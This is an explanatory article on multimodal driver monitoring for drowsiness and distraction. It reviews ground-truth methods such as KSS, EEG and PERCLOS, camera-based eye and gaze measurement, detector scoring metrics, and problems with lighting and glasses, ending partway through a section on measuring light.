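# Multimodal driver monitoring for drowsiness and distraction: combining camera, motion and speech signals, and how reliable the detections are

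## Drowsiness, distraction and how they are established

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software in a vehicle to estimate the driver's state, and warns the driver or intervenes when that state looks dangerous. The two main targets are drowsiness, in which the driver is between alertness and sleep and struggles to stay awake, and distraction, in which the driver is paying attention to something other than driving. Carmakers have sold such systems since the mid-2000s, and the European Union now requires new cars to warn of both.

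The most familiar sensor is a near-infrared camera pointed at the driver. It works at night because it lights the face with infrared light that the driver can barely see. Other systems use the steering-angle sensor or the forward camera that tracks lane markings, instead of monitoring the driver directly. Researchers have also tried microphones, heart-rate sensors and scalp electrodes. Engineers call each kind of signal a modality and use the term fusion for combining several signals into one estimate.

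Driver monitoring systems all follow much the same steps from sensor to warning. Software turns the raw signal into a measurement, such as how far the eyelids are open or how much the car wanders in its lane. It collects measurements over a period of time, converts them into an estimate of the driver's state, and compares the estimate with a threshold. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) describes two very different systems. The RVS-350, a camera that fleets stick to the windscreen, sounds an alarm when the eyes stay closed for more than two seconds, or for four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving a lot just before. Mercedes-Benz's Attention Assist, from 2009, has no camera on the driver. It analyses steering movements together with more than 70 other parameters, including crosswind and road smoothness,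 and displays a coffee cup symbol as its warning.

Both devices measure something that tends to accompany drowsiness rather than drowsiness itself, so anyone who builds or evaluates such a system first has to determine the driver's actual state in some other way.

### The states a system has to tell apart

Drowsiness builds over minutes or hours. An example is a nurse driving home from a night shift who blinks slowly and drifts towards the edge of the lane. In much of the road-safety literature, "fatigue" means the same thing as drowsiness.

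A microsleep is an involuntary lapse into sleep lasting up to a few seconds. The driver's eyes close, their head dips, and they may wake without knowing it happened. *Automatically Detected Microsleep Episodes in the Fitness-to-Drive Assessment* (Skorucak, Hertig-Godeschalk and colleagues, 2020) analysed simulator drives by 18 healthy young adults after a night without sleep and found a median microsleep duration of 3.4 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 94 metres in that time.

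Visual distraction means looking away from the road at something unrelated to driving, either in one long glance or in many short ones. Fredriksson, Lenné and colleagues (2021), in *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*, call the second pattern visual time sharing. The driver splits attention between the road and another task, often for 20 to 30 seconds, and each glance may be too short to seem alarming. Manual distraction means taking a hand off the controls to do something else, such as unwrapping a sandwich. Cognitive distraction means thinking about something other than driving, and the eyes may stay on the road throughout. For example, a driver who is replaying an argument may stare straight ahead and still pull out in front of a cyclist in plain view. Texting combines visual, manual and cognitive distraction.

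Cognitive distraction is hard to detect with a camera. Deans and colleagues report that experts interviewed for the American road-safety regulator believed gaze direction cannot reveal mind-wandering, or a driver who looks but fails to see. Hands on the wheel are even weaker evidence of attention, since they do not show where the driver is looking.

An unresponsive driver is someone who has had, for example, a heart attack or a seizure at the wheel. Such events are rare and unpredictable. Fredriksson and colleagues knew of no agreed way to classify the accompanying behaviour, so they treat unresponsiveness as drowsiness or distraction that continues after warnings.

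### How many crashes

Estimates of the harm vary widely by source. From 2016 to 2021, excluding the pandemic year 2020, British police recorded fatigue as a contributory factor in an average of 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction in 6.4%. For collisions that killed or seriously injured someone, the shares were lower, at 2.2% and 4.3%. Deans and colleagues compare these figures with European estimates of 10–25% of collisions for fatigue and 10–30% for distraction.

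American figures vary just as widely. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 2.4% of crashes for drowsiness. *Feeling sleepy?* (Anderson, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives 7% of all crashes and 13–21% of those with serious injury or death, and mentions an estimate of 40% for highway crashes. For distraction, the federal count for 2023 was 8% of fatal crashes and 13% of all police-reported crashes.

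The estimates vary partly because they count different things. Some give a share of fatal collisions, others a share of all collisions. The 29–48% that Fredriksson and colleagues quote for fatal and serious crashes covers inattention as well as distraction.

The larger problem is a lack of evidence. An officer at the roadside can test a driver's breath for alcohol, but as Skorucak and colleagues point out, there is no equivalent test for sleepiness and therefore no legal limit. The officer has to rely on what witnesses saw and what the driver admits, and the driver may be dead or have good reason to keep quiet. Deans and colleagues think the British figures are almost certainly too low for this reason. More thorough studies, such as those in which raters watch in-car video of the minutes before a crash, will find more drowsiness, but they can also count drowsiness that did not contribute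 to the crash.

The police figures seem to be a minimum, and nobody has established an upper limit. The added risk to a drowsy driver is better established. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 70,098 drivers in which drowsiness doubled the risk of a crash.

### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss a dangerous driver or needlessly warn a safe one, and a single number rarely measures both errors. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 one-minute stretches of driving, 50 of them dangerous.

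| Invented counts | Driver in danger | Driver alert and attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous episodes that the system detects: 40 of 50, or 80%. The other ten are missed detections.
- The false alarm rate is how often the system warns an alert, attentive driver: 95 of 950 decisions, or 10%. With one decision a minute, that makes six false alarms an hour. Some papers report specificity instead, which is the remaining 90%.
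- Precision is the share of warnings that are correct: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1: 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity), here 0.43.

AUC can't be calculated from this table alone, because it is based on the scores that the detector produces before anyone sets a threshold. It is the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but it doesn't show how many false alarms that threshold would produce.

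Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide when danger is rare. A detector that never warned anybody would score 95%, higher than the hypothetical detector's 89.5%.

Precision falls as danger gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same. With 5 dangerous minutes in the thousand instead of 50, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would give 4 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Skorucak and colleagues' results show this effect in software that detects microsleeps, tested on recordings of ten people who were trying to stay awake in a dim room. On the recordings made after a sleepless night, its sensitivity was 70.0% and its precision 81.1%. When the researchers added recordings of the same people from before the sleepless night, sensitivity stayed at 70.0% but precision dropped to 66.2%. Most drivers on most trips are awake, so a precision figure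 from exhausted volunteers in a laboratory will overstate the system's precision on the road.

### Finding out the driver's true state

All of these scores depend on knowing which minutes were dangerous. Engineers call this knowledge the ground truth, though it is less certain than the name suggests.

The simplest method is to ask drivers to rate their own sleepiness. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) runs from 1 to 9. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) describes 1 as "extremely alert", 7 as "sleepy, no effort to keep awake" and 9 as "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". Torbjörn Åkerstedt, who helped to develop the scale, explains in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* that the key idea was to make the top step an overpowering sleepiness that everyone could recognise. Experimenters usually ask for a rating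 every 5 to 15 minutes, and each rating covers the previous 5 or 10 minutes.

Anderson and colleagues provide good evidence that drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness predict dangerous driving. They had 16 shift workers drive round a closed track for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night's work, with a safety observer who had a second brake. The drivers stopped every 15 minutes to rate their drowsiness. The observer had to brake in six of the 16 drives after night work and in none after sleep. The ratings predicted a braking event in the next 15 minutes with AUCs above 0.81, and noticeable symptoms preceded every such event. The ratings were worse at predicting lane crossings, a milder failure, with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.65.

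The KSS is weaker for comparing people. *Poorer objective but not subjective driving performance* reports on 32 adults who drove a simulator five times over 29 hours awake. Judging by their steering and crashes, half were vulnerable to sleep loss and half were resistant. The vulnerable half rated themselves no sleepier than the others until the last drive, after 25 hours awake. So KSS ratings may track one driver's decline through the night quite well, but the same rating may mean a different level of danger for another driver.

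Trained observers can rate drowsiness without questioning the driver. Uchiyama and colleagues, most of them at Toyota companies, had three raters score video of drivers' faces in five-second clips, from 1 (fast eye movements, regular blinks) to 5 (closed eyes, head tipping forward or back). The 17 drivers, all in their twenties, spent a day in a simulator. The observers' scores, averaged over five minutes, had a correlation of about 0.76 with the drivers' own KSS ratings and about 0.86 with how much the car wandered in its lane. Both figures are converted back from the transformed values in the paper. The study design favoured high correlations, because the researchers kept only people whose KSS ratings had moved back and forth across the line between 7 and 8. The method is also slow, since an hour of video makes 720 clips and requires 2,160 judgements from the three raters.

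On a real motorway, observers did much worse. Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013), in *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, had an observer in the back seat rate the sleepiness of 24 drivers on a three-level scale every five minutes, while the drivers rated themselves on the KSS. The two ratings agreed on whether sleepiness had risen, fallen or stayed level in 677 of 921 comparisons, but in 631 of those neither rating had changed. When drivers reported becoming sleepier, the observer noticed it in 15 of 89 cases.

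Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As people get drowsy, slower rhythms strengthen, and a burst of them can mark a microsleep. Because the recording is continuous, EEG can time an event to the second, which neither self-ratings nor five-minute averages can do. But it is hard to decide what counts as a microsleep. Standard sleep scoring works in 30-second blocks and misses microsleeps entirely. Anderson and colleagues required at least three seconds of slow activity, while Skorucak and colleagues accepted one second if the eyelids were at least 80% closed. In Skorucak and colleagues' simulator recordings, 38.5% of microsleeps were shorter than three seconds, so the choice of rule changes the count considerably. Brain rhythms also differ between people, movement in a car disturbs the signal, and ordinary drivers will not wear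 the electrodes.

Reaction-time tests measure whether a person responds, which is what matters most directly. In the psychomotor vigilance test, the participant presses a button whenever a signal appears, and the experimenter counts lapses, which are late or missing responses. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, calls vigilance the aspect of performance most sensitive to sleepiness. But the test interrupts whatever the person is doing, so it is better suited to use before or after a drive and doesn't measure vigilance during it. Uchiyama and colleagues, for example, gave it for ten minutes before each simulated drive.

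PERCLOS is the share of a time window in which the eyelids are almost closed, usually at least 80%. Software can update it continuously over a rolling window, without questionnaires or electrodes. It became popular after a 1998 experiment in which ten adults stayed awake for 42 hours and PERCLOS tracked their reaction-time lapses more closely than the other measures, including EEG and blinks. Later findings are more mixed, according to Abe's review. Researchers disagree about how far the eyelids must close to count and whether to exclude fast blinks, and some have sampled the eye twice a second and others 120 times. In one simulator study, losing two to four hours of sleep did not change PERCLOS. On a closed track, 29 hours without sleep raised it in young adults but not in those aged 50 to 65, even though the older drivers' lane keeping got worse. Drivers can evidently have dangerous lapses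 of attention before their eyelids droop.

The usual reference for visual distraction is coded gaze, in which people or eye-tracking software label each video frame with what the driver is looking at, such as the road, a mirror or the phone. Most errors come from interpreting these labels. A look at the mirror is part of driving, and Fredriksson and colleagues leave open at what point in a series of short glances a driver becomes distracted. Coded gaze does not reveal cognitive distraction, so experimenters commonly give the driver a mental task, such as arithmetic, and label the period by the task, without knowing how much attention the driver gave it.

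### A seller's case against the others

Optalert's *Driver drowsiness ground truths compared* argues that the industry should replace KSS and EEG as references with the Johns Drowsiness Scale (JDS), which Optalert sells and its software computes from eyelid movements. Optalert calls the JDS the best predictor of drowsy driving errors and says that people are bad at judging when to stop. Its main evidence is a track study of people who had been awake for 32 to 34 hours. When the JDS and KSS were both set to catch every dangerous case, their false alarm rates were 6% and 18%. For severe impairment at the end of the drive, the AUC was 0.99 for the JDS and 0.93 for the KSS.

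An AUC of 0.93 is high, so it is a poor argument against the KSS. Anderson and colleagues, who measured eyelids with Optalert's own glasses, concluded that drivers are aware of their sleepiness, which is nearly the opposite of the company's view. The company's argument about differences between people is stronger, and the 29-hour simulator experiment supports it. The company is also right that asking a sleepy driver a question can rouse them.

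Abe's review does not support the claim that the JDS is best, as it finds no single index that is the optimal marker of drowsiness at the wheel. Abe credits the JDS with the most thorough validation of any measure on a single device, but also lists direct comparisons in which other measures performed better. In one, blink duration was better at identifying simulator crashes, and in others, simpler eyelid measures better predicted reaction-time lapses.

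### When the label is the problem

Suppose a driver gives a KSS rating every five minutes and has one two-second microsleep. At 30 frames a second, each rating covers 9,000 frames of video, and the microsleep fills only 60 of them. If engineers copy a rating of 8 onto every frame, they label thousands of frames of open, attentive eyes as dangerous, and if the rating is 6, they label the microsleep as safe. The software cannot recover the timing of the microsleep from either label. The KSS suits slow estimates of drowsiness over minutes, but a microsleep detector needs labels from EEG or closely timed video of the eyes.

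Averaging drowsiness ratings helps only a little. *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* describes asking for ratings every ten minutes and averaging the driver's rating with those of two trained observers. An average of 7 or above counts as drowsy, and 5 or below as aware. Averaging makes the label steadier but still cannot show when a change occurred within the ten minutes. The method also excludes averages between 5 and 7, where the hard cases are, so a detector will look better than it would if it were tested on them.

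The other fault is circularity. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani, 2026) describes a webcam system that marks each frame as eyes open or eyes closed and uses PERCLOS as its sign of drowsiness. If an engineer tests such a system against PERCLOS from a better eye tracker, agreement shows that the webcam measures eyelids properly, but it is no evidence that the driver was drowsy. The 55-year-old whose eyes stay open while the car drifts counts as alert in both measurements, so the score does not reflect the error.

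Observer ratings are also partly circular as a test of a camera system, because the raters watch the same eyelids the camera measures. EEG rules that require closed eyes have the same problem. Reaction-time lapses and lane departures are more independent references for a camera. For a system that uses steering data, however, lane departures are circular, and the face or EEG is a better reference.

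## Reading the face and eyes under changing light

A driver-facing camera produces a grid of brightness values, typically 30 times a second. Software finds the face in the grid, locates the eyes and mouth, and measures how far the eyelids are open, which way the head points and where the eyes are looking. Each step depends on the one before, so if glare hides the eyes, the later measurements will be wrong or missing.

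### Lighting the face

Engineers have been lighting drivers with near-infrared lamps for more than thirty years. According to *Unobtrusive Vital Sign Monitoring in Automotive Environments*, Nissan researchers reported tracking eyes this way in 1994, and another group measured PERCLOS in truck drivers in 1998.

Most of these lamps emit at 850 or 940 nanometres, just beyond the red end of visible light. Ordinary camera chips are more sensitive at 850, but the driver may notice a faint red glow. At 940 the lamp is invisible, and sunlight interferes less by day because water vapour in the air absorbs part of it at that wavelength. However, the picture is dimmer because the chip detects less of the light. To compensate, the lamp can fire short, bright pulses while the shutter is open, and a filter over the lens can block most other wavelengths.

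Exposure is how long the sensor collects light for each frame. Too short an exposure makes the picture dark and grainy, while too long an exposure turns bright skin featureless white and blurs a moving eyelid. Software adjusts the exposure continually, which works when the light changes slowly and falls evenly. When the sun comes through a side window, one half of the face can be many times brighter than the other, so no single exposure suits both.

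Near-infrared images also look unlike the colour photographs used to train most vision software, and developers sometimes use artificial images to make up for this. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) describes a way to make artificial images look more like real near-infrared ones, tested on three networks that outline objects inside a car. On cabin images, the best versions closed only 20–28% of the performance gap between training on artificial images and training on real ones. Outlining improved most for seat parts. One network got worse at outlining glasses, which is a serious weakness for a system that has to detect the eyes behind them.

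### Finding the face

A face detector searches each frame for a face and draws a box round it. Camera position affects how often it finds one. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms* (Fernández, Usamentiaga and colleagues, 2016) cites a system that found the face in 85% of cases with the camera under the rear-view mirror and 93% with it on the dashboard. The detector was trained on faces turned no more than about 45 degrees, and a dashboard camera gets a more frontal view. A camera on the steering column also helps to tell whether the driver is looking up or down, although the wheel can block its view in a bend.

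Face detection can be much worse on the road, especially when the driver looks to the side. *Driver Gaze Region Estimation Without Using Eye Movement* (Fridman, Langhans and colleagues, 2015) used 1.86 million video frames of 50 people driving on an American motorway, with human labels for where each driver was looking. The software found a face in 77.5% of the frames. The rate was 88% when drivers looked at the centre console but 47% when they looked left.

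Fernández and colleagues suggest using such failures as a signal, because if software that tracks frontal faces well suddenly stops detecting one, the driver has probably turned away. That inference is only safe when nothing else could have hidden the face, such as a hand, the steering wheel or the sun.

Face detection has improved since those studies. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that camera systems had got much better in the two or three years before 2025. But trackers still lose the driver's head, and *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) deals with the intervals when they do and return no gaze measurement.

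Once the software detects a face, it places landmarks, which are points on features such as the corners of the eyes, the eyelids and the lips. Zambrano, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue*, used MediaPipe, a free Google package that places 468 landmarks. This kind of software can fail on unusual faces. Deans and colleagues found that the specification for the RVS-350, the windscreen camera for fleets, excludes people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows.

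### How far the eyes are open

The eye aspect ratio (EAR) turns six landmarks into a measure of eyelid opening. Two landmarks mark the corners of the eye, and the other four form two pairs, each with one point on the upper lid and one directly below it on the lower lid. The ratio is the sum of the two lid distances divided by twice the width of the eye:

EAR = (first opening + second opening) ÷ (2 × width)

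If an eye is 30 pixels wide in the picture and both vertical openings are 9 pixels, the eye aspect ratio (EAR) is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.30. If the lids droop until both openings are 3 pixels, the EAR falls to 6 ÷ 60 = 0.10. Because the EAR is a ratio, it stays the same when the driver leans back and the eye appears two-thirds as large.

The EAR does change with other head movements. Turning the head to the side makes the eye look shorter from corner to corner, which raises the EAR, while tipping the head forward or back changes how open the eye looks. At this image size, landmark errors that change each opening by one pixel also shift the EAR by 0.033, a sixth of the difference in EAR between the open eye and the drooping one.

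To compute PERCLOS, the software marks the driver's eyes as closed or not closed in each frame, then calculates the percentage of frames marked closed. If the eyes are closed for nine seconds in a minute, that is 270 of 1,800 frames, or 15%. Three closures of three seconds each, which would be very dangerous, give the same 15% as 45 blinks of a fifth of a second, so systems usually add a rule about single closures. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study of sleep apnoea, counted a driver as drowsy when PERCLOS reached 30% or any closure lasted two seconds.

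The details of the calculation can change the result. That study divided the time the eyes were closed by the time the camera could measure them. If the camera had lost the face for 15 seconds of the minute, nine seconds of closure would be 20% instead of 15%. The webcam system in El Sahmarany and colleagues' review counts a closure only after more than four closed frames in a row, to exclude quick blinks. At 30 frames a second, four frames last 0.13 seconds, so many ordinary blinks would still count.

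Calling the result PERCLOS is also a problem when an EAR threshold determines which frames count as closed, because PERCLOS usually requires the lids to be at least 80% closed. For the eye that measures 0.30 when open, a threshold of 0.21 counts it as closed when the opening has shrunk by only 30%, so a driver's squinting could add to the total.

Monitoring systems also measure blinks, mainly their rate and duration. The rate is hard to interpret, and El Sahmarany and colleagues' review describes blinking as becoming both more and less frequent with drowsiness. Duration is more useful, since lids that close and reopen slowly are a familiar sign of sleepiness.

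A single frame contains very little information about drowsiness. In *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained software on eye aspect ratio (EAR) values and tested it on drivers who were not in the training data. With one frame at a time, the AUC was 0.532, barely above guessing. With 30 consecutive frames, about a second of video, it rose to 0.624. That is still poor, and the data covered only four drivers, but the gain makes sense because a closed eye in one frame may be the middle of a blink.

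### Why one threshold does not fit everyone

People's eyes differ in shape, and researchers have not settled on a threshold. *Association of Visual-Based Signals with Electroencephalography Patterns in Enhancing the Drowsiness Detection* lists published values from 0.16 to 0.28.

Suppose a driver has naturally narrow eyes that are 30 pixels wide and open 6 pixels when fully alert, giving an EAR of 0.20. A system with a threshold of 0.23 would count the eyes as closed in every frame and report a PERCLOS of 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.18 would fix this driver's false alarms, but a driver who normally measures 0.30 could then have their lids lowered by a third, to 0.20, and still count as alert.

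Zambrano and colleagues had this problem. They measured 27 alert drivers, whose EAR averaged 0.257 with a standard deviation of 0.021, and used a fixed threshold of 0.23. They consider the threshold well supported because it is about 1.3 standard deviations below the average. But if EAR is normally distributed, about 10% of alert drivers would fall below the threshold and seem to have closed eyes. In their test of eye closure, the system was wrong for three of the 27 drivers. They attribute the errors to smaller eyes, whose EAR was below the threshold even when open. This kind of fault will affect some groups of drivers more than others.

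Personal calibration replaces the shared threshold with one based on the driver's own eyes. *Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection* sets it halfway between the person's open-eye and closed-eye values. If both drivers have a closed-eye value of 0.10, the narrow-eyed driver gets a threshold of 0.15 and the driver with an open-eye value of 0.30 gets 0.20. Neither sets off a warning when their eyes are normally open.

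It is hard to tell when the driver is in a normal state. *Journey tracker* takes its baseline from the first ten minutes of the drive, assuming that people are rarely drowsy so soon after setting off. That assumption fails for a nurse driving home from a night shift, who may be drowsy before starting the engine. The system would then learn slow blinks and drooping eyelids as normal. Storing a baseline from earlier trips would help if the car can identify the driver.

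Another option is to recalculate the threshold continuously, as the sleep apnoea study did from a smoothed version of the recent EAR. This adjusts for changes in light or posture during the trip. However, a threshold that follows the signal too quickly will fall during a long eye closure, when a stable threshold matters most.

### Where the driver is looking

Software describes head pose with three angles: yaw for turning left or right, pitch for nodding, and roll for tilting towards a shoulder. It typically finds them by rotating a generic three-dimensional head until its features line up with the landmarks. Real heads differ from the generic one, and a driver's height and seat position change the camera's viewing angle. Zambrano and colleagues' system detected all the deliberate looks to the left, right, up and down, but it also classed seven of 27 people as distracted when they were facing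 the road. The researchers attribute these errors to the fixed limits on yaw and pitch.

Gaze estimation adds the direction of the eyes. The older method uses the infrared lamp's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye rotates, the pupil moves relative to this bright spot, and the system calculates gaze direction from the distance between them. Newer methods train a neural network on pictures of faces with known gaze directions. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to establish how reliable these networks are in real driving.

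The system then has to determine where the driver is looking. One way is to extend the gaze direction as a line from the eyes through a three-dimensional model of the cabin and check whether it meets the windscreen, a mirror or the radio. The other is to train a classifier to predict the gaze zone directly from the image. *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation* (Rangesh, Zhang and Trivedi, 2020) uses seven zones: forward, left mirror, right mirror, rear-view mirror, speedometer, radio, and a combined zone for closed eyes or looking at the lap.

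Gaze zones tolerate small errors because the estimated line of sight only has to end in the right zone. At a distance of 70 centimetres, an error of three degrees moves the end of the line by under 4 centimetres. This is harmless in the middle of the windscreen, but it could matter a great deal if the driver is holding a phone just beside the speedometer.

Finding what the driver looked at outside the car is harder still. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting* cites a system whose average error was 187 pixels on a road view 1,920 pixels wide, about a tenth of its width. That is too coarse to tell whether the driver looked at a cyclist or at a parked car next to the cyclist.

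A glance made with the eyes alone is harder to detect than a turn of the head because it produces much less movement in the image. At a scale of about one pixel per millimetre, where an eye is about 30 pixels wide, rotating the eyeball by 15 degrees shifts the pupil by about 3 pixels. Turning the head by the same angle shifts the tip of the nose by roughly 25 pixels and moves the other facial landmarks too. Reflections, blur or a drooping lid can easily hide the smaller movement of the pupil.

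Fridman and colleagues tested a system that estimated which of six regions a driver was looking at without eye data, using only landmarks on the nose, brows, mouth and jaw. It was right 44.1% of the time on new drivers, compared with 17% for guessing. Training on three seconds of labelled video per region from the same driver raised accuracy to 65.0%. People evidently combine head and eye movements in different ways, so calibration helps here as well as with eyelids.

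Accuracy rose to 91.4% when the system kept only its most confident decisions, which left about 11 a second from a camera running at 30 frames a second. The 91.4% slightly overstates how well the system works, though. The system was right mainly when the head moved with the glance, so the discarded frames probably included many glances made with the eyes alone.

Some systems treat head and eye movements separately. *Multi-Index Driver Drowsiness Detection Method Based on Driver's Facial Recognition* describes a system with one alarm for a head turned too far for too long and another for eyes that are off-centre while the head faces forward.

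Looking down can also be confused with drowsiness, because the upper lid follows the eye downwards. A driver reading a message in their lap can have almost the same EAR as one who is falling asleep. Rangesh and colleagues avoid having to tell these apart by combining closed eyes and looking at the lap into one zone. A car could reasonably warn the driver in both cases, but it would record a texting driver as drowsy or a drowsy driver as texting.

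### Yawns, phones and hands

Yawn detection often uses the mouth aspect ratio, which applies the EAR formula to the lips. It can mistake talking or laughing for a yawn, and it can miss yawns because many people cover their mouths. When Zambrano and colleagues ran their system on a public set of still images, its precision for yawns was 36.84%, which they attributed partly to covered faces. In live tests it recognised 23 of 27 yawns, but the participants were acting, and some didn't open their mouths fully.

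Engineers train neural networks on labelled pictures or video clips to detect a phone at the ear or a hand reaching into the back seat, because no such formula exists for these actions. The system in *Enhancing Driver Monitoring Systems Based on Novel Multi-Task Fusion Algorithm* (2025) takes 60-frame clips from three cameras, aimed at the face, the hands and the whole body. It recognises ten activities, four positions of the hands relative to the wheel, and whether the driver is looking at the road. The paper gives changing gear as an example of why the combination helps. The driver may glance down with one hand off the wheel. A system that measures only gaze would classify this as dangerous, but one that recognises the action can hold back the warning.

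The EAR formula can time an eyelid closure to within a frame and runs on cheap hardware, and an engineer can find out why it went wrong by looking at six points. But it does not detect phones, hands or posture. A trained video network can detect these and can learn movements that nobody has written a formula for, such as the whole sequence of a yawn behind a hand. However, it can recognize only the categories in its training data, and it is difficult to find out what its output was based on.

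Trained networks can also replace the formula for the eyes. In *Real-time driver drowsiness detection using transformer architectures*, Hassan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained one that distinguished open from closed eyes with 99.15% accuracy on a collection of eye pictures. This is an impressive result for detecting closed eyes, but it is only weak evidence that the network can detect drowsiness, because drivers can have lapses of attention with their eyes open.

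### What vision-language models add

A vision-language model takes in pictures or video and answers in text. It is attractive for driver monitoring because nobody has to list every possible activity in advance. A fixed classifier has to assign a driver peeling an orange to its nearest category, perhaps "eating" or "reaching", whereas a vision-language model can describe the action.

So far the descriptions have been unreliable in the details. Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, wrote 460 precise descriptions for an existing collection of driver videos, for example splitting "interacting with laptop" into opening, working on and closing it. They tested three models and used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, to score how well the models' descriptions matched theirs. Further training on the new descriptions raised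 the score from 66 to 76. Even during training, the researchers had trouble getting a model to tell a newspaper from a magazine, though that mistake hardly matters for safety.

Small specialised models have also beaten general ones at simpler tasks. *InCarEmo* (2026) compared them on fatigue, such as dozing and yawning, and on distraction, such as drinking and smoking:

| Model | Fatigue accuracy | Distraction accuracy |
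|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, smaller version | 41.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, larger version | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| Small model trained on the same dataset | 84.6% | 81.1% |

The small model had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same dataset, while the general models were given no examples. The general models are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. For now, it makes sense to measure eyelids and gaze with small, fast software and to use a vision-language model for unusual activities that take several seconds, because a slower answer is still useful for those.

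### Sun, tunnels, headlights and glasses

Low sun can wash out part of the face or cast hard shadows across it, so that the system misplaces facial landmarks. It also makes alert drivers squint, which the system can misclassify as drowsiness even when the camera measures the eyelids perfectly.

When a car enters a tunnel, the camera's exposure is still set for daylight, so the face may look dark for several frames until the camera adjusts. The face may be overexposed when the car leaves the tunnel. The infrared lamp reduces these changes because its light stays constant, but sunlight also contains near-infrared and can be much stronger than the lamp.

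Passing headlights cause the same problem for a shorter time. Zambrano and colleagues deal with them by requiring an abnormal measurement to last for a set period before the alarm sounds. This also delays the warning when the danger is real. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a one-second wait.

Developers can easily miss such faults in a simulator. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) notes that simulated driving usually omits or badly reproduces sun glare, reflections from sunglasses and poor light.

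Glasses reflect the sky, the dashboard and the infrared lamp. If a reflection covers the pupil, the software can't measure the pupil's position. The software can also mistake a reflection near the pupil for the one on the cornea. In *TabletGaze* (2015), an indoor study of people using tablets, reflections were visible in half the videos of people who wore glasses and strong in 26.3%.

Two studies measured how glasses affect gaze estimates. *Evaluation of Appearance-Based Methods and Implications for Gaze-Based Applications* (2019) tested three methods outside cars, with four participants who wore glasses. Rangesh and colleagues used an infrared camera next to a car's rear-view mirror, and the last row shows their result for seven gaze zones.

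| Method | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera, geometric model of the eye | 5.4° error | 6.3° error |
| Ordinary camera, trained network | 2.8° error | 4.5° error |
| Commercial infrared tracker | 1.0° error | 1.4° error |
| Infrared camera in a car, trained network | 82.4% correct | 61.2% correct |

The infrared tracker was the most accurate both with and without glasses. In the car, however, accuracy with infrared still fell sharply when the driver wore glasses, even though the training pictures included people with glasses. Without such pictures, it fell much further, from 87.0% to 33.3%. These car figures come from a single driver who was not in the training data, so the gap may be very different for other people.

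The same network was more accurate at night (75.3%) than by day (69.9%). This makes sense because the camera's own lamp provides most of the light at night, so the picture changes little from one road to the next. A camera that relies on visible light has more trouble in low light. *Technologies for detecting and monitoring drivers' states* (AL-Quraishi, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes a webcam system that was less precise in low light than in daylight.

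Rangesh and colleagues tried to solve the glasses problem with a network that removes glasses from the image while preserving gaze direction, and this improved their results. But when a reflection completely hides the pupil, the network has to generate an eye based on others in its training data, and that eye may look realistic even if it is wrong.

Many dark sunglasses let near-infrared light through, so an infrared camera can see the driver's eyes clearly even when a passenger can't. Some lenses block infrared as well, leaving the system with only head pose, the mouth and the hands. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot lets the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. According to its manual, quoted by Deans and colleagues, it won't switch on, or will become unavailable, if the driver wears glasses that block infrared light or have extremely dark or polarising lenses. Combining visible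 and infrared cameras may help with some lenses. Jirjees, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Multimodal System for Real-Time Driver Fatigue Detection and Cognitive Load Assessment*, report good results from this, but tested their system on only one driver.

How much driving time these problems affect depends on the camera, the driver and the road. *Faster R-CNN and Geometric Transformation-Based Detection of Driver's Eyes* cites a road experiment in which a two-camera commercial eye tracker produced unreliable data for 23% of the distance driven. The experimenters had restricted glasses, mascara and beards, so the tracker might have been less reliable with ordinary drivers.

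### Using the light as a measurement

A system can cope better with bad light if it measures the light and takes it into account. It can judge the light from the image's average brightness, the share of pixels that are pure white or black, the contrast around the eyes, and how much the facial landmarks jump between frames. The sensor that switches on the headlights gives an independent reading. Software can also use the time and the car's position and heading to work out whether the sun is in the driver's face.

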